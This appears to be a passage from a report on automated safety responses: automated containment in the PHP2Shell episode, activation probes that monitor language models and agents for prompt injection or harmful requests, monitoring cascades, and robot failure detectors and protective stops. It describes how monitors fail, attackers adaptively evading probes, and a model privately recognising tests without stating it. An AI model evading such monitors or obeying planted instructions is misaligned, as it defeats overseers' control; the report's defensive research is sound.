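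Before the fix was released, the UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, advised organizations in *Critical security issue affecting PHP* to prepare for immediate updates and to consider taking systems offline if they could not fix them at once. Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that several governments took websites down before the fix was available, and that companies including Nintendo took services offline while they dealt with the flaws.

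Attackers first tried to exploit the flaw on October 17, four days before the fix, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Cloudflare counted hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours of the announcement and millions by the next day. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. A senior German official said his agency had expected the attackers to be much faster (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

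Successful attacks came later and in small numbers. The security company Dream found 24 compromised firewalls, most attacked on October 23 and 24, in a campaign it attributed to a Chinese group. Another company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful attacks by October 29, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) noted that the mass attacks many had feared had not appeared by October 27.

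In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The absence of mass attacks probably had more to do with how hard the flaws were to use, and the need to fit each attack to a particular system, than with the precautions. Only about 10 million of the 42 million PHP services reachable from the internet had received the fix by October 27, so attackers still had plenty of targets.

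Nobody could be sure of that on October 21, so it does not make the shutdowns a mistake. By the formula for the laptop and the server, taking a site offline was sensible where an interruption would do little harm, as with a city's information page that is down for an afternoon. The case for shutting down was weaker for the banks and airlines in Japan that took services offline, although they also had more to lose from a break-in.

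People made these choices over hours and could read as much analysis as they wanted. Only the filtering had to happen in milliseconds. The US cybersecurity agency advised organizations to find all their systems that ran PHP and update them or take them offline, and said filters could sometimes provide temporary protection. In this case, preauthorized blocking was most useful for giving people time to make slower and better decisions.

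### How much authority to give the software

The case for wider authority is strongest at night and in small organizations. If nobody is on duty until eight in the morning, an attack detected at three gets no response for five hours unless containment is automatic. Average breakout times have also fallen so far that even a staffed security team cannot easily respond in time if someone must first notice an alert, understand it and get permission to act.

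The main argument against authorizing responses in advance is that an intruder can provoke them by making healthy machines look infected. A record of 99% correct containments is limited reassurance, because it comes mostly from attacks by intruders who were trying to avoid detection. An intruder who wants to trigger the defense will make healthy machines resemble the cases to which the software assigns the highest confidence.

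False reports can have the same effect without any attacker. Greig (2026) writes in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that during the PHP episode, two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, each reported successful attacks and then retracted their reports. If a company's software took its website offline whenever a trusted vendor reported successful attacks, the site would have gone offline unnecessarily.

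A limit on the total number of responses reduces this risk, much as a trading firm limits its running total of orders as well as each order. Suppose a company has 5,000 laptops and lets its software isolate 50 an hour without a person's approval. If each isolation costs the company $500, an attacker could trigger at most $25,000 of disruption in the first hour, compared with $2.5 million if the software could isolate all the laptops. The company could also bar the software from disconnecting a server and its backup at the same time.

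Exempting important machines altogether is riskier, because an intruder who finds an exempt machine can work from it undisturbed. Microsoft advises against such exclusions for a similar reason. Narrow automatic responses, such as blocking a single account, protect a critical server better than no automatic response.

The limit also slows the response to a real attack. If an attack hit 500 laptops, the software would isolate 50 and leave the other 450 connected until a person raised the limit. A company that sets such a limit still needs someone on call who can raise it within minutes.

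## Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that turns a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into a warning score. Order limits, safety envelopes and isolation rules, by contrast, restrain a system from the outside. The model doesn't have to write anything, so a probe can monitor decisions that leave no time for visible reasoning.

### How a probe works

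Suppose a company's email agent may come across messages in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, such as to forward all invoices to an outside address. The company wants an alarm before the agent obeys. An engineer could build a probe in five steps:

1. Run the agent on a few thousand messages and label each one by whether the agent obeyed a hidden instruction.
2. Save the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the network, for every token.
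3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups as well as possible.
4. Combine the scores of the individual tokens into one score per message.
5. Choose a threshold above which the software raises an alarm.

The classifier computes

score = sigmoid(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations for one token, w is an equally long list of weights and b is a constant. To get w · a, the software multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any number x into one between 0 and 1. Take a toy layer with two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1. A token with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82. A token with activations of 0.2 and 0.6 gives −1.2, or a score of 0.23.

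How the software combines these scores can determine whether the probe works. Suppose a message has 1,000 tokens, of which ten form the hidden instruction and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.06, hardly more than for a harmless message. Taking the highest score gives 0.9, but a single odd token in a harmless message can then set off the alarm. A compromise is to average every run of ten neighboring tokens and take the highest average. The hidden instruction still scores 0.9, while one odd token raises the average of its run to only 0.14.

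To choose the threshold, the engineer runs the probe on harmless messages that were not in the training data. If 10 out of 1,000 score above 0.7, a threshold of 0.7 gives a false alarm rate of about 1%.

### Why probes are cheap

A probe adds very little computation because it reads activations the model already has to compute. A network with 2 billion parameters does roughly 2 billion multiplications per token, while a linear probe on 2,048 activations does 2,048. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probe uses about a millionth of the computation a separate language model would need to read the same text.

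The software also has to copy the activations to wherever the probe runs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed this on a 7-billion-parameter model. With one request at a time, the delay was too small to measure. With eight requests at once, copying added 0.067% to the time for one run of the network. These figures don't include the time to run the probe.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a free tool of the same name for attaching probes to live models, and reports how long the probes themselves take to run. On a laptop processor, the simplest check took about 24 microseconds and a small neural network about 160. Eight of these small networks added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time that GPT-2, a small, old language model, took to generate it. The share would probably be larger on the chips that run modern models, because those chips generate each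 token faster. Khatri has not yet published timings for them.

A one-millisecond delay hardly matters to a driving model that plans a new path every 100 milliseconds. It would matter in high-speed trading, where even the 24-microsecond check takes more than ten times as long as running the smallest network STAC timed. A trading firm would have to build the probe into the same chip as the network.

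### Stopping an action or only reporting it

With an inline monitor, the system waits for the score before it acts, which adds delay but means an alarm can stop the action. An asynchronous monitor runs in parallel and only reports, so it adds no delay but lets the action go ahead. Other software may still use the report to halt the rest of a long movement or block the next order.

An inline monitor needs a time limit, or a stalled probe would stall the whole system. If the probe exceeds the limit, a fail-open design lets the action go ahead and a fail-closed design blocks it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors, and failing closed for safety checks where unchecked output is worse than a response that is cut off.

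The choice is harder for a car. If the monitor fails open, the car follows an unchecked path, and an attacker can switch off the protection by overloading the probe. If it fails closed, the car needs another path to follow, such as the stored stopping path from a minimal-risk maneuver. By default, Undercurrent stops enforcing the time limit after five failures in a row and waits for as long as the probe takes, a delay that a chatbot user might accept but that would be unacceptable in a moving car.

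Asynchronous monitors can fall behind the model. In one of Khatri's tests, a probe took 100 milliseconds per token while the model produced a token about every 47 milliseconds. The model ran at full speed, but the software discarded about half of the activations unread. When Khatri made the model wait for the probe, generation took twice as long.

Stopping the model also takes time. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, completes at least one more step after an alarm before it stops. For a chatbot, this means an extra word or so. A robot model may output a whole movement in one step, so separate software would have to hold the movement back until the monitor's score arrives.

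### What probes catch in language models

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether probes could recognize high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer might lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o write training examples, such as a complaint about dangerous negligence at a construction site and a quarrel about where to have dinner. They removed examples that were ambiguous or could be classified from single words, then trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model.

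The probes were tested on six datasets from other sources, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The usual summary score for such tests is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. By this measure, the probes were about as good as medium-sized language models that read the text. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%.

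Real traffic would be harder, because the researchers also removed unclear cases from the test data. But adding 32 labeled conversations from the intended setting to the training data improved the probes considerably, so a company that knows where it will use a probe should collect examples there.

Google uses probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. These requests are hard to identify because a criminal and a company's own security team may ask nearly the same question. The researchers trained their probes mostly on short prompts and tested them on other inputs, including very long prompts, conversations with several turns and attempts to evade the model's safeguards.

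The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when asked to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Earlier designs had trouble with long prompts, where they missed short harmful passages among thousands of harmless tokens or flagged harmless ones. Designs that take the highest score of any token, or the highest average over ten neighboring tokens, did better. Training on long prompts was another option, but it would have cost more than ten times as much.

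McKenzie and colleagues found, by contrast, that probes that took the whole conversation into account generally did best, probably because the stakes often depend on all of it and not on one passage. An engineer therefore has to know what the harm looks like before choosing how to combine the scores.

Neither study shows that probes can withstand a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not substantially reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts to evade the probe.

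### A false-alarm budget that did not hold

A probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Suppose an email probe scores 100 harmless messages, and 8 of them, perhaps security newsletters that quote hidden instructions, score higher than every real attack, while the other 92 score lower than every attack. The AUROC is 0.92. But if the company will accept false alarms on at most 5% of harmless messages, it has to set the threshold above every attack's score, so the probe catches no attacks.

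Gao saw much the same result with AgentDojo, a test in which some of the tool results an AI agent receives contain a planted instruction. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Just after the agent received the planted instruction and before its next action, the probe read the model's activations and predicted whether the agent would obey. The agent attempted each case ten times, because its responses vary. A case counted as a false alarm if the probe flagged any attempt in which the agent did not obey.

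One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But when false alarms were limited to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

Gao's main probe read only the last token. With a 10% limit on false alarms, it caught 20 of the 38 cases but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases that had at least one safe attempt, or 18.67%. Gao had set the threshold using 100 other cases with safe attempts, with a margin that should have kept the false-alarm rate below 10% with 95% confidence. If the test cases had been similar to those, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 1 in 570. The rate was nearly double the limit, apparently because the test cases involved new user tasks, even though they came from the same benchmark.

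The experiment covers one small model and one kind of attack, and a few more cases could change the percentages noticeably. Probes did better on the high-stakes conversations. Again with a false alarm budget of 5%, a classifier based on the words alone caught 38% of cases, a probe caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%. The actual false alarm rates were all below 1%. Gao concludes that a good ranking doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, and that companies have to test the threshold themselves under the conditions in which they will use it.

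The threshold can also go out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined the effect of updating a model but keeping the old probe and threshold. Ordinary updates changed the false alarm rate but barely affected the AUROC, so a company that checked only the AUROC would have missed most of the failures. Resetting the threshold on examples known to be harmless returned the rate to its target. Using live traffic for this is riskier, because an attacker could send messages designed to shift the threshold.

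The same model gives slightly different activations on different servers because computers round numbers differently depending on the number format and how many requests they process together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models and compared their verdicts across such setups. When the prompts were identical, only 0.076% of verdicts changed.

The differences were larger once the models had started writing. Rounding sometimes led a model to choose a different word, which changed the rest of the text. When the generated words differed, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% when the words matched. An investigator who reruns a recorded case should therefore give the model the original text instead of letting it generate new text. These probes classified film reviews and spam, so the rates could be different for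 dangerous behavior.

### Ten decisions a second

Even a 1% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when a system makes decisions quickly. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a 1% rate gives 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

Few of the probe's alarms would be correct if dangerous decisions were rare. Suppose one decision in a million is dangerous, or about one every 28 hours, and the probe catches 43% of them, as it did in the high-stakes test. A million decisions would produce about 10,000 false alarms and an average of 0.43 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 23,000 would be correct. In the high-stakes test, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have made about 98% of alarms correct, because half of the conversations were high-stakes.

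The formula for isolating a laptop also applies here. Acting on an alarm makes sense only if the harm it might prevent is more than 23,000 times the downside of acting. A car could reasonably respond by easing off the accelerator slightly or saving more detailed data for later review, but not by braking hard every ten seconds.

The count also depends on whether the errors occur together. Gao calculates that ten independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, give a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the errors always occur together, the chance stays at 5%. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so a car's errors would probably come in runs. If each shadow on the road set off 36 alarms in a row, 360 alarms an hour would amount to ten incidents.

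Waiting for two alarms in a row, as Yu and colleagues did when comparing a car's text with its path, helps most when errors are independent. It would then cut false alarms from 360 an hour to about 4, but add another 100 milliseconds of delay. It would hardly help with errors that come in long runs.

A lower rate is also harder to verify. To be 95% sure that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate below α, an engineer needs at least this many independent harmless cases:

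n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

Verifying a false-alarm rate of 5% takes at least 59 cases, and verifying 1% takes at least 299. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent that used business software through a web browser, only 23 cases were available, so Gao set no threshold. At ten decisions a second, one false alarm per day of continuous operation would be a rate of 1 in 864,000, which takes about 2.6 million cases to verify. A car makes that many decisions in three days, but they are far from independent, so the real test would take much longer.

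### A fast probe that calls a slower check

One way to reduce false alarms is a cascade, in which a probe screens every case and passes the doubtful ones to a slower and better monitor. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the request goes through.
- If the score is above the upper threshold, the software treats the request as an attack.
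- If the score is in between, a language model reads the request and decides.

When the cascade sent only 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its second step, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide. Running Flash on every request would have cost far more. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a cascade beat both of its parts at the same cost, even when the second model was worse than the probe, apparently because the two made different mistakes.

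For a fast system, the time the second monitor takes matters more than the computation the cascade saves. Suppose a car has 100 milliseconds per decision and its second monitor takes 102, like the fastest judge in Yu and colleagues' tests. If the probe refers 8% of decisions to that monitor, the average delay is only about 8 milliseconds, but every referred decision misses the deadline, and those are the ones the probe is unsure about. The cascade then works no better than the probe alone, unless the car can do something safe while it waits, such as slow down.

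Other systems have time for a second check after a probe raises an alarm. In the earlier example of an infected laptop, the software had 7 seconds left before the intruder could spread, enough for a language model to review the alarm. The robot arm that takes 800 milliseconds for a movement also leaves enough time, if it can safely stop halfway. OpenAI uses a longer chain of checks to monitor AI agents inside the company. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

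The second step can also be part of the probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary linear probe and add further terms only if the score is unclear, for instance between 0.2 and 0.8. The first extra term multiplies pairs of activations, which a linear probe can only add. In the email example, one activation might be high when a message mentions invoices and another when it mentions an outside address. Either mention is normal by itself, but a high product means that both occur together, which is more suspicious.

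On some models, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% for particular kinds of harmful request. The cascade performed about as well as computing every term each time, and on average it took little more computation than a linear probe. It needs no second model and no text, so it suits short deadlines much better than a language-model monitor does. But every step uses the same activations, so the cascade can't detect anything those activations don't contain.

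A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because a dangerous case that gets a very low score never reaches the second step. A company can lower the bottom threshold to miss fewer dangerous cases, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter could accept a false alarm rate of 20% to 40%. At ten decisions a second, a rate of 20% would send two harmless cases a second to the next step. If each check took 3.75 seconds, as with one of the judges in the driving tests, the company would need about eight copies of the judge running at once, and more than 37 further decisions would be made before each answer arrived.

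### Whether a score can replace written reasoning

Probes still work when a model writes nothing, which is a clear advantage over reading its reasoning. This matters more as models do more without text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey treats this as a reason to improve monitoring of activations and put it to use.

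But written reasoning can reveal problems nobody was looking for. Someone who reads that a model plans to delete the wrong folder will understand the problem even if no one had anticipated it. A probe for hidden instructions would probably miss it, because a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. A company could train 20 probes for 20 kinds of harm, but if each had a 1% false alarm rate and their errors were unrelated, at least one would go off in about 18% of harmless decisions (1 − 0.99²⁰). The company might also have no real examples of the rarest harms to train on.

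A score also comes without an explanation. If the email probe outputs 0.93, the software can show a person the message and the ten tokens with the highest average, and the person can judge whether they contain an instruction. With a driving model, a high score might point only to a patch of the camera image, and the overseer could not tell whether the model had misjudged a cyclist's speed or missed the cyclist. A sentence of visible reasoning such as "the lane ahead is clear" would at least suggest where to look.

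Gao states a more theoretical objection as a proposition. A model computes its activations from its input, so an observer with unlimited computing power and a copy of the model could work out everything they contain from the same input. A working probe therefore doesn't prove that it has found a hidden intention, because it may have learned to recognize suspicious input, as a good text classifier would. This objection is weaker in practice for fast systems, because no such observer exists and a capable language model would take too long. A probe that recognizes danger in time is useful whether or not it has found an intention.

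Even a perfect reading of the activations could not always predict the agent's action. In 31 of the 82 AgentDojo cases, the agent obeyed the planted instruction in some attempts but not in others. The outcome depends partly on the random choice of words after the probe reads the activations, so the probe can at best estimate the probability that the agent will obey.

Researchers have started to translate activations into sentences, which would supply some of the missing explanation. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has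 to carry information about the activations. When the researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had taken a situation for a test without stating this in its output.

Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description could contain a false detail that does not harm the reconstruction. The method can also be too slow, as long visible reasoning is. At 10 milliseconds per token, a 40-token description takes 400 milliseconds to write, which is too long for a decision due in 100 milliseconds. The method could still run asynchronously or in a later review.

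In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team has also shifted its priority from explaining networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. UK AISI, writing about monitoring in general, describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as poorly understood.

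There is even less evidence for fast systems, since all of these tests used language models that read text. The next section covers research that has tried probes on robots. Until there are comparable results for cars, a carmaker has good reason to keep a verified braking rule as the main protection and let a probe trigger only mild responses, such as leaving more room behind the car ahead.

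## Robots: failure detectors and protective stops

A robot carrying a cup across a kitchen can drop the cup or hit someone. A few seconds' warning of a drop may give the robot time to adjust its grip or call for help. There is much less room for error in avoiding people, so industrial engineers protect them with separate sensors and brakes that work the same way whatever task the robot is doing.

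### What counts as a failure

A robot's policy is the model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A failure detector estimates whether the policy will fail at its task. It updates a score while the robot works and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of vision-language-action models at 80% to 90% on familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% on new ones. Failure alarms can be useful in practice. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) at Siemens connected a camera-based monitor to a system that could recover from errors. The system completed 35 of 40 real attempts at packing reels into a tote, and the monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake.

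But these researchers define failure as not completing the task. Dropping a cup on an empty floor counts as a failure. If the robot arm struck a bystander and still delivered the cup, the run would count as a success, and a detector would be trained to classify it as one. High accuracy on these tests is therefore no evidence that a detector would prevent injuries.

### What the detectors measure

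Most of the tests report AUROC, which is also used for probes on language models. Here it compares failed runs with successful ones. Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs, and if the failed run scores higher in 80 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Researchers usually use each run's highest score, so the AUROC doesn't show when the alarm would have come. A detector can reach 1.00 even if its score rises only after a dropped cup has hit the floor.

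Sentinel, a monitor introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), checks whether a robot's successive plans agree. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and plan again. If a policy plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the other 8 cover the same moments as the first half of the next plan. If one plan passes a box on the left and the next passes it on the right, the robot may be about to hit the box. Because a policy may choose at random between two good routes, Sentinel samples many plans each time and adds up the differences over the run.

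A robot can also act consistently but wrongly, for instance by placing an object in the wrong spot. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures. Sentinel therefore also sends video to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. The two checks together caught 93%. The video model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable if the robot has only stalled.

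On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and flagged one of ten successes. The alarms came on average 9.6 seconds into the attempt. Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

**Activations.** SAFE detects failures by passing the activations from the policy's last layer to a network of one or two layers, trained on successful and failed runs. In simulation, one version averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones, and added less than a millisecond per check. On a real robot arm, SAFE raised alarms after the policy froze or an object slipped from the gripper.

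**Progress.** Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, train a linear probe to estimate how much of the task remains. They need only successful demonstrations, because the clock supplies the labels: a quarter of the way through a demonstration, 75% remains. During a run, the monitor computes

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / μ)

where t is the time so far and μ is the average length of a successful run. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, 25% should remain after 15. If the probe's estimate is 70%, the score is 0.45 and the robot is well behind.

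On 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the probe's AUROC was 0.91. Each check took 0.026 milliseconds. With false alarms limited to 5%, the probe caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. Run length may explain some of this performance, because failed runs tend to be long, and once a run lasts longer than μ, the score keeps rising even if the probe's estimate stays the same.

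The real-robot tests used 120 runs across six tasks and measured how well each monitor distinguished moments after a failure from normal ones. The paper reports an average AUROC of 0.78 for Progress Probes and 0.73 for one version of SAFE, but the six task scores it lists for them average 0.72 and 0.58, respectively. Progress Probes scored lowest on the coffee-bean pouring task, at 0.26, well below chance. In that task, the arm can move normally while a few beans miss the bowl.

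**Predicted consequences.** Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, score a movement before the robot makes it:

1. A detector turns the current camera images into a list of numbers and computes a risk score from it.
2. A predictor takes that list and the proposed movement, and estimates what the list will be afterward.
3. The detector's scoring step computes a second risk score from the predicted list.
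4. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

If a gripper is about to close beside a plate instead of on it, the current image may look normal even though the predicted result does not. Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor uses the movement by swapping in movements from other runs of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

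The full monitor's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 across three real tasks (folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes). The predictor added 14 milliseconds to a 67-millisecond policy call. The researchers recorded the alarms but didn't use them to stop the robot, so the tests don't show how many failures a stop would have prevented.

The table summarizes the four. The last column mixes different measures and tasks, so it can't be used to rank them. The 157 milliseconds for Sentinel's consistency check comes from Liu and colleagues' timings.

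| Detector | Evidence | Needs failed runs for training | Added time per check | Result on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Changes of plan, plus video | No | 157 ms, or 14 s for video | 10 of 10 failures caught, 1 of 10 successes flagged |
| SAFE | Activations | Yes | Under 1 ms | AUROC 0.58 |
| Progress Probes | Estimated progress | No | 0.026 ms | AUROC 0.72 |
| ReAP | Images and proposed movement | Yes | 14 ms | Balanced accuracy 0.80 |

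Computing time rarely makes these warnings late. Progress Probes can run hundreds of times in the time ReAP takes to make one prediction, yet in simulation its first alarm came, on average, 60% of the way through a failed run. The monitor can't raise an alarm until the robot has fallen noticeably behind.

### Foresight or false alarm

An alarm raised before anything has gone wrong might be the most useful kind, because the robot can still change course, but it might also be a false alarm in a run that happened to fail later. Liu and colleagues compared several monitors on runs of a policy called π0, 60 of which failed. The counts in the table are averages over five threshold settings, and the share of successes flagged is calculated from the balanced accuracy they report.

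| Monitor | Failures caught (of 60) | Successes flagged | Average alarm time, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 59.4 | 93% | 12% before the failure began |
| Sentinel's consistency check | 56.4 | 78% | 8% before |
| ReAP | 46.6 | 5% | 5% before |
| SAFE | 50.6 | 11% | 2% after |

Diff-DAgger, which measures the policy's uncertainty about its actions, gave the earliest warnings and caught almost every failure. But it also flagged 93% of successful runs, and a monitor that flags nearly every run early will flag failures early too. ReAP's lead is more convincing because it flagged few successful runs. With another policy, OpenVLA, ReAP's average lead grew to 8% of the run, but it also flagged about 27% of successful runs.

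Training can also make a detector raise alarms too early. SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that this mislabels the normal movements before the mistake. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the detector learns to treat the good grasp as a warning sign. The paper's method trains the detector so that its highest failure score in a failed run is above its highest in a successful one. It also takes the sharpest rise in the score as the likely start of the failure and trains the detector to give higher scores on average after that point than before it, so the good grasp can keep a low score.

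It also matters how researchers decide when a failure began. Liu and colleagues had a language model estimate the moment from sampled images. A better test would be to return to the moment of each alarm in a simulator, let the policy continue 100 times with different random choices, and count the failures. If 80 runs failed, the alarm was justified even if the original run succeeded, whereas only 5 failures would mean it was probably a false alarm, even if the original run failed.

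### Strong in simulation, uncertain on a real robot

A score doesn't show what is going wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to explain failures as well as detect them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In OpenVLA, about 50 of 16,384 features were active at a time.

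A program then tried to match each feature to a concept from a fixed list, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". It kept a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, including in runs not used to choose the name. The monitor tracks which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, the monitor can report that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

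The researchers also forced individual features on to see whether the robot's movements changed. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. In another policy, π0.5, forcing on a feature named for one direction moved the arm the opposite way, even though the name still predicted what the robot would do when nobody interfered.

Detection worked well in most of the simulations. With OpenVLA, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 on three groups of tasks. With π0.5, it was 0.99, and the monitor caught 99% of failures while flagging 3% of successes. With a third policy, LingBot-VLA, the AUROC was only 0.58 and 0.72. For that policy, the researchers scored only the opening frames so that the length of a run could not reveal its outcome, and many of the failures happened after those frames.

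On a real arm running π0.5, the AUROC was 0.70 for putting a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups. The stove task had 11 failures and 8 successes, and the failure scored higher in about 62 of the 88 possible pairs of one failure and one success. With so few attempts, the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.95. For the cups, it runs from 0.33 to 0.86. Both intervals include 0.5, so neither result rules out guessing. A monitor that used all the activations did about as well, and its intervals also included 0.5.

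Ahmed and colleagues argue that the problem was how little of each failure the real recordings contain, not the small number of attempts. When they cut the simulated OpenVLA data down to the same numbers, the median AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00. In the real recordings, an operator stopped the arm about two seconds after things went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure. In simulation, failed runs continued to the time limit, and 64% to 66% of the frames showed it.

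That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the policy, tasks and cameras also differ. If it is right, the simulated scores are less informative, because they partly measure how well a detector recognizes the long aftermath of a failure. A useful detector has to work in the two seconds before a competent operator would stop the robot.

A variant that averaged several monitors did better on the stove task. It caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm. Its AUROC was 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. The researchers had fixed all the variants in advance, but this was the best of them, so a new test might well give a lower score.

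Liu and colleagues consider an alarm before the failure begins an advantage, while Ahmed and colleagues suspect that irrelevant differences between runs trigger it. On two groups of OpenVLA tasks, 29% to 38% of the alarms from the monitor that used all the activations came before the failure. For the best version with named features, the share was 7% to 21% across all three groups. But Ahmed and colleagues sometimes date a failure by the time when 90% of successful runs would have reached a stage that the failed run never reaches. A gripper can miss the bowl well before then, so some of the "early" alarms may have come after the actual mistake.

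The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned the monitor's record into a short note, which gave the correct failure type in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and 3 of 8 cases on the real stove task. A repair team could start from such a note but would still need to watch the video.

### Stopping for people

None of these detectors is fast or reliable enough to protect someone who walks up to a robot. In the 9.6 seconds before Sentinel's average alarm, a person walking at 1.6 meters per second, the speed engineers normally assume, covers about 15 meters. Industrial safety instead relies on a few physical quantities that engineers can measure without understanding the policy:

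- A safety-rated sensor, such as a laser scanner, detects anything that enters a zone around the robot.
- A separate controller checks the robot's speed and position, whatever movement the policy has requested.
- In robots designed for contact, force limits keep a collision below the level that would injure the part of the body it hits.
- If a measurement breaks its limit, a protective stop halts the robot. It is automatic, unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers.

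A safety rating applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake. Engineers often design these chains to performance level d, which means they average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Sentinel's real-robot test had 20 attempts, far too few to show that level of reliability even with a perfect score.

A protective stop serves the same purpose as the fallback controllers described earlier. Standing still is usually safe for an arm bolted to the floor, so false alarms do little harm. If a scanner stops the arm for a passing cart, the factory loses a few seconds of production.

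The robot has to begin stopping while the person is still far enough away. A simplified version of the standard formula for this separation distance is

S = v_h (T_d + T_s) + v_r T_d + B + C

The person approaches at speed v_h, and the robot moves toward them at v_r. T_d is the time to detect the person and trigger the stop, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to halt. B is the distance the robot covers while braking, and C is a margin for measurement errors and for an arm that reaches past the sensor.

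Suppose detection takes 0.2 seconds and stopping 0.3. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 meters in that time. An arm moving at 1 meter per second travels 0.2 meters before it starts to brake and 0.15 while braking. With a margin of 0.2 meters:

0.8 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.35 meters

If a model first reasoned for one second about whether to stop, the person would cover 2.4 meters and the arm 1.2 before braking:

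2.4 + 1.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 3.95 meters

The robot would need almost nine times as much floor area around it. But at half the speed and with the same braking force, the arm needs only about 0.9 meters.

As with emergency braking in a car, the robot can reason at length as long as the stop doesn't wait for that reasoning. A failure detector can also request extra stops, for example when a policy seems about to drop something heavy. It should never be able to cancel a stop triggered by the scanner, because the person's safety would then depend on the detector.

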